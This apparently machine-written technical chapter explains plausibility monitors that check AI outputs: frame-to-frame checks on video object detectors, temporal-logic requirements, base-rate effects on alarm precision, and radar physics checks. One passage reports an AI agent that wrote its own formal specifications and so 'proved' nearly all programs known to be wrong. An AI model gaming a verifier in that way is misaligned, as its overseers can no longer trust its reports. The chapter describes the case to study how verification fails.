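# Plausibility monitors: checking AI outputs against knowledge of the world

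## What a plausibility monitor is and how its results are counted

A plausibility monitor is a separate component that checks what an AI system has just produced against facts that any correct output should respect, and raises an alarm when the output conflicts with them. It does this without redoing the system's work, by relying on facts that are easy to state, such as that cars persist from one moment to the next or that a cited book cannot have a future publication date. Engineers build such monitors because AI systems make errors that testing before release does not find, and because a running system usually has no correct answers to compare its outputs with.

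*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an object detector run on video. An object detector draws a rectangle, known as a bounding box, around each thing it recognises in an image and adds a label, such as "car", and a confidence score. Over three consecutive frames, the detector boxed a car, missed it, and boxed it again. We can tell that something went wrong without checking the street again, because cars do not disappear for a fraction of a second.

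A monitor that catches a car missing from one frame has five parts. The *output* is the list of boxes for each frame. The list doesn't link the box in the first frame to the box in the third, so an *extraction* step has to establish that they belong to the same car, for instance by pairing boxes that overlap heavily. The *constraint* is that a car does not vanish for one frame. The monitor then returns a *verdict*, which can be a pass, an alarm, a severity score, or "cannot tell". The *response* to the verdict may be a line in a log, a corrected box filled in from the neighbouring frames, or a fallback, which is simpler or safer behaviour that takes over after an alarm, such as braking.

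Extraction deserves more suspicion than it tends to get. If the pairing step confuses two similar cars, the monitor may raise an alarm over boxes that were fine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor is only as valid as the representations that turn physical and neural states into events a program can check. Some properties cannot be monitored at all because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future. Others are hard to write in code even though they are easy to write in English, such as the example in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) that a robot gripper should not drop an object before it reaches the deposit box. A robot that works from camera images may have no variable called "holding", and writing formal constraints over what a neural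 network has learned remains an open problem.

Designers need to specify the response to a violated constraint as fully as the constraint itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that, for each condition they monitor, designers write down the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The deadline is easy to forget, but an alarm that arrives too late for safe braking does not help the passengers, however accurate it is.

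A plausibility monitor has the same five parts when the output is text. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting each piece from what came before. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or sending messages, and chooses its next step from the results. A judge model is a language model that decides whether another model's output passes a check. Judge models are attractive because many constraints on text, such as "the reply must not contradict the refund policy", are hard to express as exact code. But they also bring the weaknesses of language models into the monitor. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a comparison in which a judge model had to decide whether each program met its specification. The judge abstained on none of the 206 entries, and each verdict was only "an opinion, with no checkable artifact".

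The idea is older than machine learning. Programmers have long written assertions into their code, which are statements such as "this list is not empty" that stop the program if they are false. Kang and colleagues trace their own checks back to that practice, citing Goldstine in 1947 and Turing in 1949. Checking a model's output is harder than checking a program variable, because the programmer defines what the variable means, but a box in a video frame marks a car only if the detector was right.

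### What an alarm proves and what a pass proves

A constraint is true if every correct output satisfies it, so an output that breaks a true constraint must be wrong. A pass rules out only the error that the constraint describes, and the output may still be wrong in other ways. For example, a detector passes the flicker check if it misses the car in all three frames, or if it labels the car a boat in all three.

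In Kang and colleagues' scoring convention, a severity of zero counts as an abstention, and their checks cannot return "correct". They concede that such checks "may not offer a complete specification of correctness". How incomplete the checks are depends on coverage, the share of possible errors for which the monitor has any relevant constraint. Designers can rarely calculate coverage, because they would need a list of every way the system can go wrong.

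Many useful constraints are rules of thumb, and their exceptions can cause false alarms. For example, the rule that a car does not vanish for one frame fails when a lamp post or a passing lorry hides the car. An alarm alone also does not identify the source of the error. When a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) disagree about whether a car is there, either at least one of them is wrong or the extraction step matched their outputs badly.

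Unlike a plausibility monitor, a complete check can establish that an output is correct. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof because the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that in his own run all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. Passing these checks establishes that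 the proof is correct because they cover every kind of error it could contain.

Even so, the check does not cover the translation from what people mean into what the machine tests, or the checker itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The post also counts 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. As for the checker, Lean's creator de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have proved very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, one of which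 comes with a formal proof of its own consistency.

A plausibility monitor has both of these weak points, in its extraction step and in its own code. The Lean check is complete because it uses a statement of everything a correct output must satisfy. The monitor has no such statement, and nobody knows how to write one for "these boxes are exactly the cars in this image".

### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

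An alternative is to raise an alarm whenever the detector gives a box a low confidence score, but networks can also be wrong when the score is high. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that the usual score comes from softmax, a step that rescales a network's raw outputs so that they add up to one. This rescaling doesn't guarantee that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and the scores are often too high.

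Kang and colleagues found that the most confident errors caught by their video checks were around the 94th percentile of confidence among all the boxes. A monitor that looked for low-confidence outputs would have missed them. When the model detects a car in the frames before and after but misses it in the middle one, the missing box has no score, so the researchers had to rank such errors by the average score of the surrounding boxes.

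*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from measurement uncertainty and risk. Measurement uncertainty is the statistical inaccuracy of a sensor reading, such as a car's distance of 40 metres, give or take half a metre. Plausibility is the degree of trust in a hypothesis, such as "there is a car", after checking it against prior knowledge or other sources. Risk concerns the likelihood of an event and its impact on a person. A falsely detected car on an empty lane may be as implausible as one directly ahead, but only the one directly ahead is likely to trigger an emergency stop.

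Another large body of research tries to detect unfamiliar inputs, those that differ from a network's training data, in the hope that these are the inputs the network gets wrong. However, a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of a set of test photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Even if the brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, the network still classified four out of five correctly. The same network also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as inputs can be.

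To measure the gap, they tested the approach in its best case, with a simulated detector of unfamiliar images that never makes a mistake. They could simulate one because they had assembled the test images themselves, pairing each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some of these images showed new kinds of object, some were blurred or otherwise degraded, and some carried deliberate attacks. They then counted how many of two networks' errors the perfect detector would flag. With new kinds of object, the networks cannot be right, so every alarm was justified, but the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. With degraded and attacked images, it missed more and also flagged many correct outputs.

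The 7% probably makes the perfect detector look too good. All the errors it missed were on familiar images, so it would catch a smaller share of errors where new objects are rarer than in these test sets. A plausibility monitor can catch errors on familiar images because it tests the output, whatever the input looked like, but it can miss wrong outputs that happen to be plausible.

### Three levels of check

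Plausibility checks differ in how much knowledge they require. Geissler and colleagues, who study roadside sensors for automated driving, follow earlier work in dividing these checks into three levels of increasing complexity.

A single-signal check compares one value with fixed limits, such as whether a reported car is inside the area the sensor can cover or moving at a speed a car can reach. A redundancy check compares two sources that describe the same thing, such as the camera's boxes and the lidar's. A model-based check uses a model of the world to work out what should be the case. For example, a car's speed and the tightness of its curve determine its sideways acceleration, so if no car could manage that acceleration, the reported path is wrong. A model-based check can also use the fact that two solid vehicles cannot occupy the same space. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of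 AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026), a network predicts another vehicle's position, size and heading, and a physical model computes the radar echo that such a vehicle would produce. The monitor then measures how much that echo differs from the one the radar received.

The levels carry over to text reasonably well. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests programs that check bibliographic references for fabrication, a growing problem now that authors use language models to write papers. A reference with a future date fails a single-signal check without any lookup. A reference with another paper's genuine publication number passes that check but fails a redundancy check, which compares the reference with the registered record.

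Their experiments also showed how redundancy checks can go wrong. When the language model GPT-5.1 had access to three databases of publications, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though real papers are routinely missing from one or another. With the lookups, the model caught 97% of the fabricated references but also flagged 48% of the real ones. Disagreement between two sources is evidence of an error only to the extent that the second source would have confirmed a correct output. Agreement is likewise weaker evidence that an output is correct when both sources can make the same error, as when two cameras facing the same low sun miss the same pedestrian.

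Geissler and colleagues observe that duplicate hardware can reveal a wide range of faults but is expensive and often impractical, while rules about how quantities relate take few resources to run. However, engineers know and can state unambiguously only a limited number of these relations, so some faults go undetected.

### Counting alarms and errors

Comparing a monitor's verdict with the truth has four possible results. The monitor can correctly raise an alarm on a wrong output or correctly pass a right one. An alarm on a correct output is a *false alarm*, and a wrong output that passes is a *missed error*. The *catch rate*, which most papers call recall, is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm. *Precision* is the share of alarms that point to wrong outputs. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, and it can differ greatly from the share of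 alarms that are false, which is one minus precision.

The difference between them depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the monitored system is wrong. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The monitor catches 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and raises false alarms on 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. Of its 278 alarms, 80 are real, a precision of 29%. If the system improves until only 0.1% of its outputs are wrong and the monitor stays the same, the monitor catches 8 of 10 errors and raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to about 4%.

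| Share of outputs wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 180 | 82% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | about 200 | about 4% |

In symbols, with base rate $b$, catch rate $c$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

As the monitored system makes fewer errors, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false, even if the monitor has not changed. If 0.1% of outputs are wrong and the monitor catches 80% of them, it can flag no more than about one in 1,250 correct outputs if at least half of its alarms are to be real. For a monitor that checks every frame from a camera running at thirty frames a second, that is about one false alarm every 40 seconds.

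Measured cases resemble the calculated ones. Kim and colleagues put the realistic share of fabricated references in conference papers at about 2%. At that rate, the best of the independent checkers they tested, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision of only about 16%, with a catch rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. GPT-5.1 without lookups catches 84% of fabricated references but also flags 41% of genuine ones, so about 24 of every 25 flags are false. Each flag is an accusation against a named author. Newer models now exist, and better ones will change these rates, but the same formula will apply. The formula also implies that when two monitors check the same outputs, the one with the higher ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate has the higher precision, whatever the base rate.

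This is why papers often report a measure that ignores the base rate, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is a fair way to rank detectors. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that precision changes with the base rate while AUROC and similar measures do not, and that forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy, which psychologists described decades ago. Even when a detector has a high AUROC, almost all of its alarms can be false.

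Catch rate also takes more work to measure than precision. Precision can be measured by inspecting alarms alone. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 random alarms for each of their checks and found that at least 88% pointed to real model errors. Measuring the catch rate also requires finding the errors that raised no alarm, which means labelling outputs the monitor didn't flag. Researchers often avoid this by planting errors, as Kim and colleagues did for most of their fabricated references, but the resulting catch rate only holds for errors that resemble the planted ones. Precision also depends on how common errors are in the data used to measure it. One of Kang and colleagues' data sets was television footage that their partners supplied because they knew it was problematic. Any check that raises some false alarms will have lower precision on ordinary footage.

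In most work on monitors, including that of Ferreira and colleagues, a positive is an alarm and a false positive is a false alarm. Papers on verifiers often count approvals as positives instead, so a false positive is a missed error. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), for example, it is a case in which the verifier declares an instruction satisfied when the output breaks it. The meaning of "precision" also depends on whether alarms or approvals are counted. *Neuro-Formal Verification* describes an AI agent that was free to write its own formal version of each program and then prove it correct. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the programs known to be wrong. The paper reports this as a precision of 50%, meaning that half of the approvals were deserved. Counted by alarms, the agent caught 2% of the wrong programs.

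At a base rate of 1%, the monitor in the worked example has a precision of 29% if one counts alarms and 99.8% if one counts approvals. The second figure comes from the 9,722 outputs it passes, of which 9,702 are correct. Without any monitor, 99% of the outputs would have been correct anyway.

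## Checks on how detected objects persist and change over time

A detector that processes each image separately can give different answers from frame to frame even when the scene has not changed. Kang and colleagues, whose example of a vanishing car opened the previous section, built a general tool for detecting these inconsistencies. They proposed the idea in a 2018 workshop paper, and by 2019 other groups had begun to extend it.

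They call each check a *model assertion*. It is a function, in practice a short piece of Python, that takes a list of recent inputs and outputs from one or more models and returns a severity score. A flicker check, for example, can return 1 if anything flickers, or the number of objects that flicker. The scores need no calibration, so a four need not be twice as bad as a two. The software uses only their order, for instance to decide which frames a person should label first.

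### Building checks from an identifier, attributes and a time limit

Kang and colleagues wrote three checks for traffic video. *Flicker* raises an alarm when an object disappears briefly and comes back. *Appear* raises one when an object shows up briefly and then disappears. *Multibox* raises one when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily, which usually means the detector has boxed one vehicle several times.

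Another check applies to neural networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The network's answer sometimes jumps back and forth within seconds. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, so the check raises an alarm when the answer goes from A to B and back to A in less than 30 seconds. This limit is a diagnostic convention, and a heart's rhythm can change faster than that.

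Flicker, appear and the heart-rhythm check have a common structure, and the researchers' software library, OMG, can generate such checks from three things that a developer supplies:

- a function that gives each output an *identifier*, so that the library knows which outputs belong to the same thing;
- a function that lists the *attributes* that should stay the same for that identifier;
- a time threshold $T$, the shortest period for which something may plausibly appear or disappear.

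In television footage, the identifier can be a presenter's name, and the attribute can be the gender that a model assigned to the face. Cars in traffic video have no readable name, so the developer gives each new box a number and keeps that number for as long as the box persists. The attribute is then the object's class, such as "car" or "truck". For the ECG, the identifier is the predicted rhythm, and $T$ is 30 seconds.

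OMG generates two kinds of check from these inputs. The first compares the attributes of all outputs with the same identifier. The second allows each identifier at most one change between present and absent within any window of $T$ seconds. For example, a car can drive into view, but it cannot appear, disappear and reappear within that window.

OMG also proposes a correction for each alarm. When attributes conflict, it substitutes the most common value. When an object blinks, it can delete the stray box or add a missing one, but the developer must provide the rule for placing a new box, such as averaging the positions in nearby frames. Corrections by majority vote are guesses. If a detector labels a van as a truck in six frames out of ten, the library will change the four correct labels to "truck".

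### What fifty alarms can show

The table below breaks down the precision that Kang and colleagues found by inspecting 50 alarms per check. It also gives the length of each check's code, including shared helper functions such as the one that computes how much two boxes overlap.

| Check | Alarms that pointed to a model error | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Television faces | 100% | 39 |
| Heart rhythm | 100% | 50 |
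| Flicker | 96% | 60 |
| Appear | 88% | 35 |
| Multibox | 100% | 28 |

The gaps in the flicker and appear rows come from extraction. In 6 of the 50 appear alarms, the detector's boxes were fine, but the step that assigns identifiers had lost track of the object. If errors in that step also count, every alarm in the sample pointed to a real fault. That count may suit an engineer who wants to repair the whole system, but the lower figures are better for deciding whether to distrust the detector.

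Fifty alarms are also a small sample. A detector with a true precision of about 93% could still get 50 out of 50 right, and 44 out of 50 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from roughly 76% to 95%.

These figures don't give the catch rate. The paper reports one only in an appendix, for human labels. The researchers bought labels for 1,000 random frames of street video from Scale AI, a commercial labelling company, and checked all 469 boxes by hand. The boxes were in the right places, but 32 had the wrong class. An automatic check followed each object from frame to frame and raised an alarm if its label changed. It caught 4 of the 32 errors (12.5%).

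With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 29%, and a detector may make different errors than a person. Still, the result is a useful corrective to the column of figures near 100%. The paper does not explain why the check missed the other 28 errors, but one likely reason is that a person who mistakes a van for a truck will probably do so in every frame, and the check does not flag a label that never changes.

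### Retraining on the alarms

Alarms can also help improve the detector later, since they identify examples it could learn from. Kang and colleagues applied a detector trained on still photographs to night-time video of a street. They then trained it further on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had raised flicker alarms. They used OMG's proposed corrections as labels, with no human labelling. On video from a different day, the detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 mAP.

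mAP stands for mean average precision, the usual score for object detectors. For each class, evaluators rank the predicted boxes by confidence and count a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled object closely enough. At each step down the list, they record the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of labelled objects found so far (recall). Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A perfect detector scores 100. Precision here refers to boxes and is unrelated to the precision of alarms.

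The gain is large, but some of it may come from training a detector built on photographs with frames from the street where it would be used. The paper compares only the scores before and after, with no run on 1,000 randomly chosen frames to show how much. Other gains were smaller. The heart-rhythm network's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 72.1%, and a detector for a driving data set rose from 10.6 to 14.1 mAP with corrections from a lidar model.

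Alarms can also help choose which frames to send to human labellers. The BAL algorithm starts by sampling evenly across the checks. After each round of training, it favours the checks whose alarms have become rarer, on the assumption that the detector is learning most from those examples. It still reserves a quarter of the budget for even sampling. On the street video, BAL reached 62 mAP with 40% fewer labels than either random selection or selecting the frames where the detector was least confident. Each round used only 100 labelled frames, so a few hundred human labels improved the detector considerably more than 1,000 automatic corrections did.

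Retraining a detector on flicker alarms makes those alarms less useful for monitoring it. BAL relies on the assumption that fewer alarms mean higher accuracy, but a detector can stop flickering either by finding the car in every frame or by missing it in every frame. The errors that remain after retraining will tend to be ones the flicker check cannot detect. A drop in alarms is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless someone also measures accuracy on labelled data, as Kang and colleagues did.

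### Writing a requirement as a formula

A Python function can express almost any check, but people have to read the code to know exactly what it tests. Kang and colleagues suggested that a specialised language would be better for some checks over time. Researchers in formal verification were already developing one based on temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences that uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next".

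The older temporal logics for control systems describe a fixed set of numerical signals, such as speed and steering angle. A camera frame holds any number of objects, and the number changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore lets a formula range over all the objects in a frame and store the moment at which it picked one, so that it can compare the object with its later self. Two extensions, STQL and STPL, add the areas that boxes cover, which makes it possible to require that two boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, set out STPL and translated 15 requirements from English. One of these is that each object in a frame must exist in the next two frames within one second. A slightly simplified version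 of their formula is:

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\;\Box\big((\tau - x \le 1 \;\wedge\; \mathcal{F} - x \le 2)\Rightarrow \exists b.\,(a=b)\big)$$

The first box symbol means "in every frame". The part $\forall a@x$ picks each object $a$ in that frame and stores the current moment as $x$. The second box symbol means "in this frame and every later one". In each of these frames, $\tau - x$ is the number of seconds since $x$, and $\mathcal{F}-x$ is the number of frames. If at most one second and two frames have passed, the frame must contain an object $b$ with the same identifier as $a$.

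The table below lists detections from four frames of real driving video, 0.04 seconds apart, from Hekmatnejad and colleagues' worked example. Each column is for one identifier, and each cell gives the detector's label and the left and right edges of the box in pixels.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car, 58–220 | cyclist, 479–690 | pedestrian, 522–632 | pedestrian, 861–954 | |
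| 1 | car, 61–217 | cyclist, 493–699 | pedestrian, 877–972 | | |
| 2 | car, 58–220 | pedestrian, 511–724 | pedestrian, 911–1001 | | |
| 3 | car, 56–216 | cyclist, 493–705 | pedestrian, 541–649 | car, 926–1004 | pedestrian, 938–998 |

Frame 0 contains objects 1 to 4. Frames 1 and 2 both fall within the limits, so all four objects must appear in both. Objects 1, 2 and 3 do, but object 4 appears in neither, so the requirement fails. The three objects in frame 1 all reappear in frames 2 and 3, so frame 1 causes no further violation.

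The alarm is justified, but it flags the wrong pedestrian. In frame 0, object 4 was at the right of the picture, at pixels 861 to 954. Frame 1 still has a pedestrian there, at pixels 877 to 972, but with the identifier 3. In frame 0 that identifier belonged to a pedestrian near the middle, who is the one missing from frame 1. Because the tracker (the program that assigns identifiers) reused the number, the formula counts the missing pedestrian as present. The missing pedestrian's box also lay entirely inside the cyclist's box, so the detector may have boxed one person twice in frame 0, and the formula can't show whether the mistake is in that frame or in frame 1.

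STPL can also check persistence without relying on identifiers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest replacing "the same identifier" with "a box of the same class that overlaps the original box". With that change, the pedestrian on the right passes because the boxes in frames 1 and 2 overlap the one in frame 0. The pedestrian in the middle correctly fails at frame 1. The cyclist now fails too, because the only overlapping boxes in frame 2 are labeled "pedestrian".

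A separate requirement covers such label changes. A new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. Object 2 breaks this rule in frame 2. Unstable labels matter in practice because a car predicts a cyclist's path differently from a pedestrian's, and they contributed to the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. If the rule is too strict for a given detector, engineers can relax it, for example by requiring the right class in only four frames out of five.

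A precise formula can still be wrong. The simplified formula above raises a false alarm whenever a car drives out of the picture, because the car is missing from the next two frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' formula avoids most of those false alarms by checking only objects that were absent from the previous frame, but this also makes it miss some gaps. If a car is visible for ten frames, missing for one and then visible again, the formula checks it only when it first arrives and when it returns. The next two frames satisfy the formula both times, so it doesn't detect the gap. Both formulas express the same English sentence, but the simplified one behaves like Kang and colleagues' flicker check, while Hekmatnejad and colleagues' behaves like the appear check.

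### Verdicts on a trace that has not ended

Frame 2 of the table contains objects 1, 2 and 3. All three are in frame 3, but the requirement also covers frame 4, which is not in the table. A monitor running in the car would not have frame 4 at that moment either, so it could not yet return a pass or an alarm.

*Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), describes the standard treatment, in which the monitor returns one of three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the requirement, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. In the example, frame 4 arrives 40 milliseconds later containing only objects 1 and 2, and the "?" for object 3 becomes an alarm.

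Under this definition, a verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent because it holds for every possible continuation of the stream. On a stream with no end, a requirement that begins with "always" can never become true, because a violation may still come. After the first violation it stays false, however well the detector does afterwards. A monitor in service therefore has to check the condition that follows "always" afresh at each frame and report each result separately.

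For some requirements, a monitor can never reach a verdict, however long it waits. One example is the rule that the detector must report the car ahead again and again, forever. The verdict is always "?", because a detector that has lost the car for an hour could still find it in the next frame, and one that has just found it could lose it for good. Adding a deadline, such as "at least once every second", lets a monitor detect violations.

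When software checks a recording after the drive, the same issue arises at the end of the file, where there is no next frame. STPL has an ordinary "next" operator, which is false in the last frame, and a weak one, which is true there. Whoever writes a formula may therefore decide without noticing whether an object in the last frame passes or fails.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that monitors STQL formulas while the system runs. The tool works out from each formula how many past and future frames it needs, stores that many, and delays the verdict until the future frames arrive. For the two-frame rule at 25 frames a second, the delay is 80 milliseconds.

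Reversing the rule, as their example formula does, avoids the delay. If the detector now reports an object with confidence above 0.8, well away from the edges of the picture, then it must have reported the same object in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. But this rule raises an alarm only when the lost object reappears. While the car is missing, which is when a braking system most needs the warning, the rule has no detection of it to check.

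### The computing cost

The time to check a formula depends mainly on how many objects it compares at once. If the frame has five objects and the formula has three object variables, there are $5^3 = 125$ combinations to try. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' examples use up to four or five variables, and with ten objects, five variables give 100,000 combinations.

Simple rules still take little computing time. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to a driving simulator, with a standard detector and tracker, and timed the rule about previous frames. It took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about 500 microseconds with ten. A second rule, that an object's box must overlap its previous box by at least 30%, took slightly longer. The scenes imitated known causes of failure, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road, but the experiment measured only computing time, not precision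 or catch rate.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested a monitor on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer that costs about $55, in the boot of an autonomous car during a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive on public roads. Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, so the monitor had 11.76 milliseconds to evaluate 60 formulas in each round. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 in the slowest of 612,000 rounds, so it never missed its deadline, but it had little time left for more formulas.

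SENTIL returns a margin rather than just a pass or an alarm. If the car must stay at least 5 metres from any obstacle and the nearest is 7 metres away, the margin is 2 metres. A negative margin means the rule has been violated. If a rule must hold throughout the last ten seconds, SENTIL returns the smallest margin in that period. To find it quickly, the program discards a stored value as soon as a smaller one arrives, because the older value can no longer be the minimum. The average work per reading therefore stays the same however long the period is.

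The formulas on that drive covered quantities such as lane position, following distance and the probability of a collision. They did not track individual objects from frame to frame. The timings therefore show that a cheap computer can handle many rules about a fixed set of signals, but they are little evidence that it could handle STPL formulas on a crowded street. SENTIL also reported 23 violations during the drive, but Quansah and Bonnah do not compare them with what happened on the road, so the precision of those alarms is unknown.

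### Hidden objects, slow cameras and steady errors

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule meant to avoid false alarms when one object hides another. If the detector is confident of an object away from the edges of the picture, that object may disappear in the next frame only if another object's box overlapped it. They applied the rule to human labels in KITTI, a public collection of driving videos, to look for cars wrongly marked as "largely occluded". They found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 videos. In one video of 390 images, the rule flagged three frames in under two seconds. As with Kang and colleagues' alarms, there is no count of the wrong labels it missed.

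The exception for overlapping boxes makes the check miss some real errors. When a detector loses a pedestrian who is walking past a parked car, the boxes overlap, so the check doesn't flag the loss. In a crowded street most boxes overlap something, so the check is weakest where there are the most people to detect. Rules that compare new detections with earlier frames have a different problem, which is false alarms. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises them at once, with high confidence, the rule flags an error because they appeared in the middle of the picture with no history.

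Low frame rates undermine comparisons between frames. Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker check on their driving data, which has only two frames a second. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 7 metres in half a second, so its boxes in neighbouring frames may not overlap, and it can also enter and leave the picture between frames. Designers can monitor for this problem with one of the STPL requirements, which is that each car's box must overlap its earlier box by at least 10% over three frames. If fast traffic regularly breaks that rule, the frame rate is too low for checks that match boxes by overlap.

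Better cameras and trackers would reduce all of these problems but would not help with an error that never changes, such as a trailer that the detector labels as a building in every frame. Similarly, a heart-rhythm network that reports a normal rhythm throughout a minute of atrial fibrillation satisfies the 30-second rule. Smoothing the outputs can hide an error by making it steady, as when a tracker fills the gaps in a false detection. To catch such errors, a monitor must compare the output with something other than the system's own earlier outputs, such as the possible size of a building or a second sensor's measurement of the same spot.

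## Checks against physics and against other sensors

A car's radar echo depends on where the car is, how large it is and which way it points, so a monitor can use the echo to test a network's estimates of all three. The test works on a single frame, so it can catch errors that stay the same from one frame to the next. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier describe such a monitor in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*. They designed it for the last moments before a crash, when a car may appear too suddenly for a tracker to follow. The monitor corrects the network's estimate of the car's heading, which matters a great deal at short range. If the estimate is wrong by 10 degrees, the car will be 1.7 metres to the side of its predicted path after travelling 10 metres.

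### Predicting the echo of a hypothetical car

The radar produces a set of points, each with a position, a strength and a speed towards or away from the sensor. The monitor tests the network's box against these points.

The physical model predicts the echo by first determining which sides of the box face the sensor. It divides the outer 30 centimetres of each of these sides, roughly as far as radar penetrates a car body, into 10-centimetre squares. For each square, it calculates how strong the echo should be and how many points it should contain. The strength falls with the fourth power of distance and also depends on the angle at which the radar hits the surface. Before other adjustments, the model predicts about one point per square at 5 metres and one for every two squares at 10 metres. Wheels produce extra points because the radar separates echoes by speed, and parts of a rolling tyre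 move at between zero and twice the car's speed.

The monitor compares three features of the predicted and measured echoes along each side: how far the points lie from the predicted edge, how many there are at each place, and how strong they are. For each feature it computes the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured distributions. If the two distributions were piles of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

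Suppose that one side of a car has only three squares, and that the points are spread over them as follows:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted for the network's heading | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Predicted after rotating the box | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Turning the first prediction into the measurement requires moving 30% of the points two squares, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 squares, or 6 centimetres. After the rotation, only 10% have to move two squares, and the distance falls to 2 centimetres, so the rotated box fits the echo better. Comparing each square on its own would give the same mismatch whether the misplaced points were one square away or ten.

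The monitor tries 21 headings, up to 10 degrees either side of the network's estimate. It rescales each of the three distances so that the best heading gets 0 and the worst gets 1, adds the results, and picks the heading with the lowest total. In one test frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7 out of a possible 3, and the lowest-scoring heading was 6 degrees away.

Because of the rescaling, some heading always comes out best, even if all 21 fit badly. The distances also compare shares of the points rather than totals, so five points in the right pattern fit as well as fifty. A low score is therefore not evidence that a car is there. As built, the method adjusts headings but cannot flag a box around empty space.

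### Where the correction helped and where it hurt

Engert and colleagues tested the correction on 1,192 real radar frames that they had not used to develop it.

| | Network alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Median error | 2.24° | 1.84° |
| Standard deviation of errors | 5.27° | 4.24° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
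| Average error to one side (bias) | −0.36° | 0.68° |

The mean error and the standard deviation both fell by about 19%. The bias grew and changed direction, though it is still small.

A more serious problem is that the method changes headings that are already right. On a separate set of 7,324 frames, the researchers gave the physical model the car's true position and heading, so the best correction was always zero. The model still rotated the box by 3.35 degrees on average. More than half of the network's headings in the test frames were closer to the truth than that, so the correction probably made many good estimates worse while it repaired the bad ones, though the paper doesn't report how many. One remedy would be to keep the network's heading unless another fits clearly better, but the published method always chooses the heading with the lowest score. The worst 5% of the network's errors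 exceeded 11 degrees, which is more than the search can fully correct.

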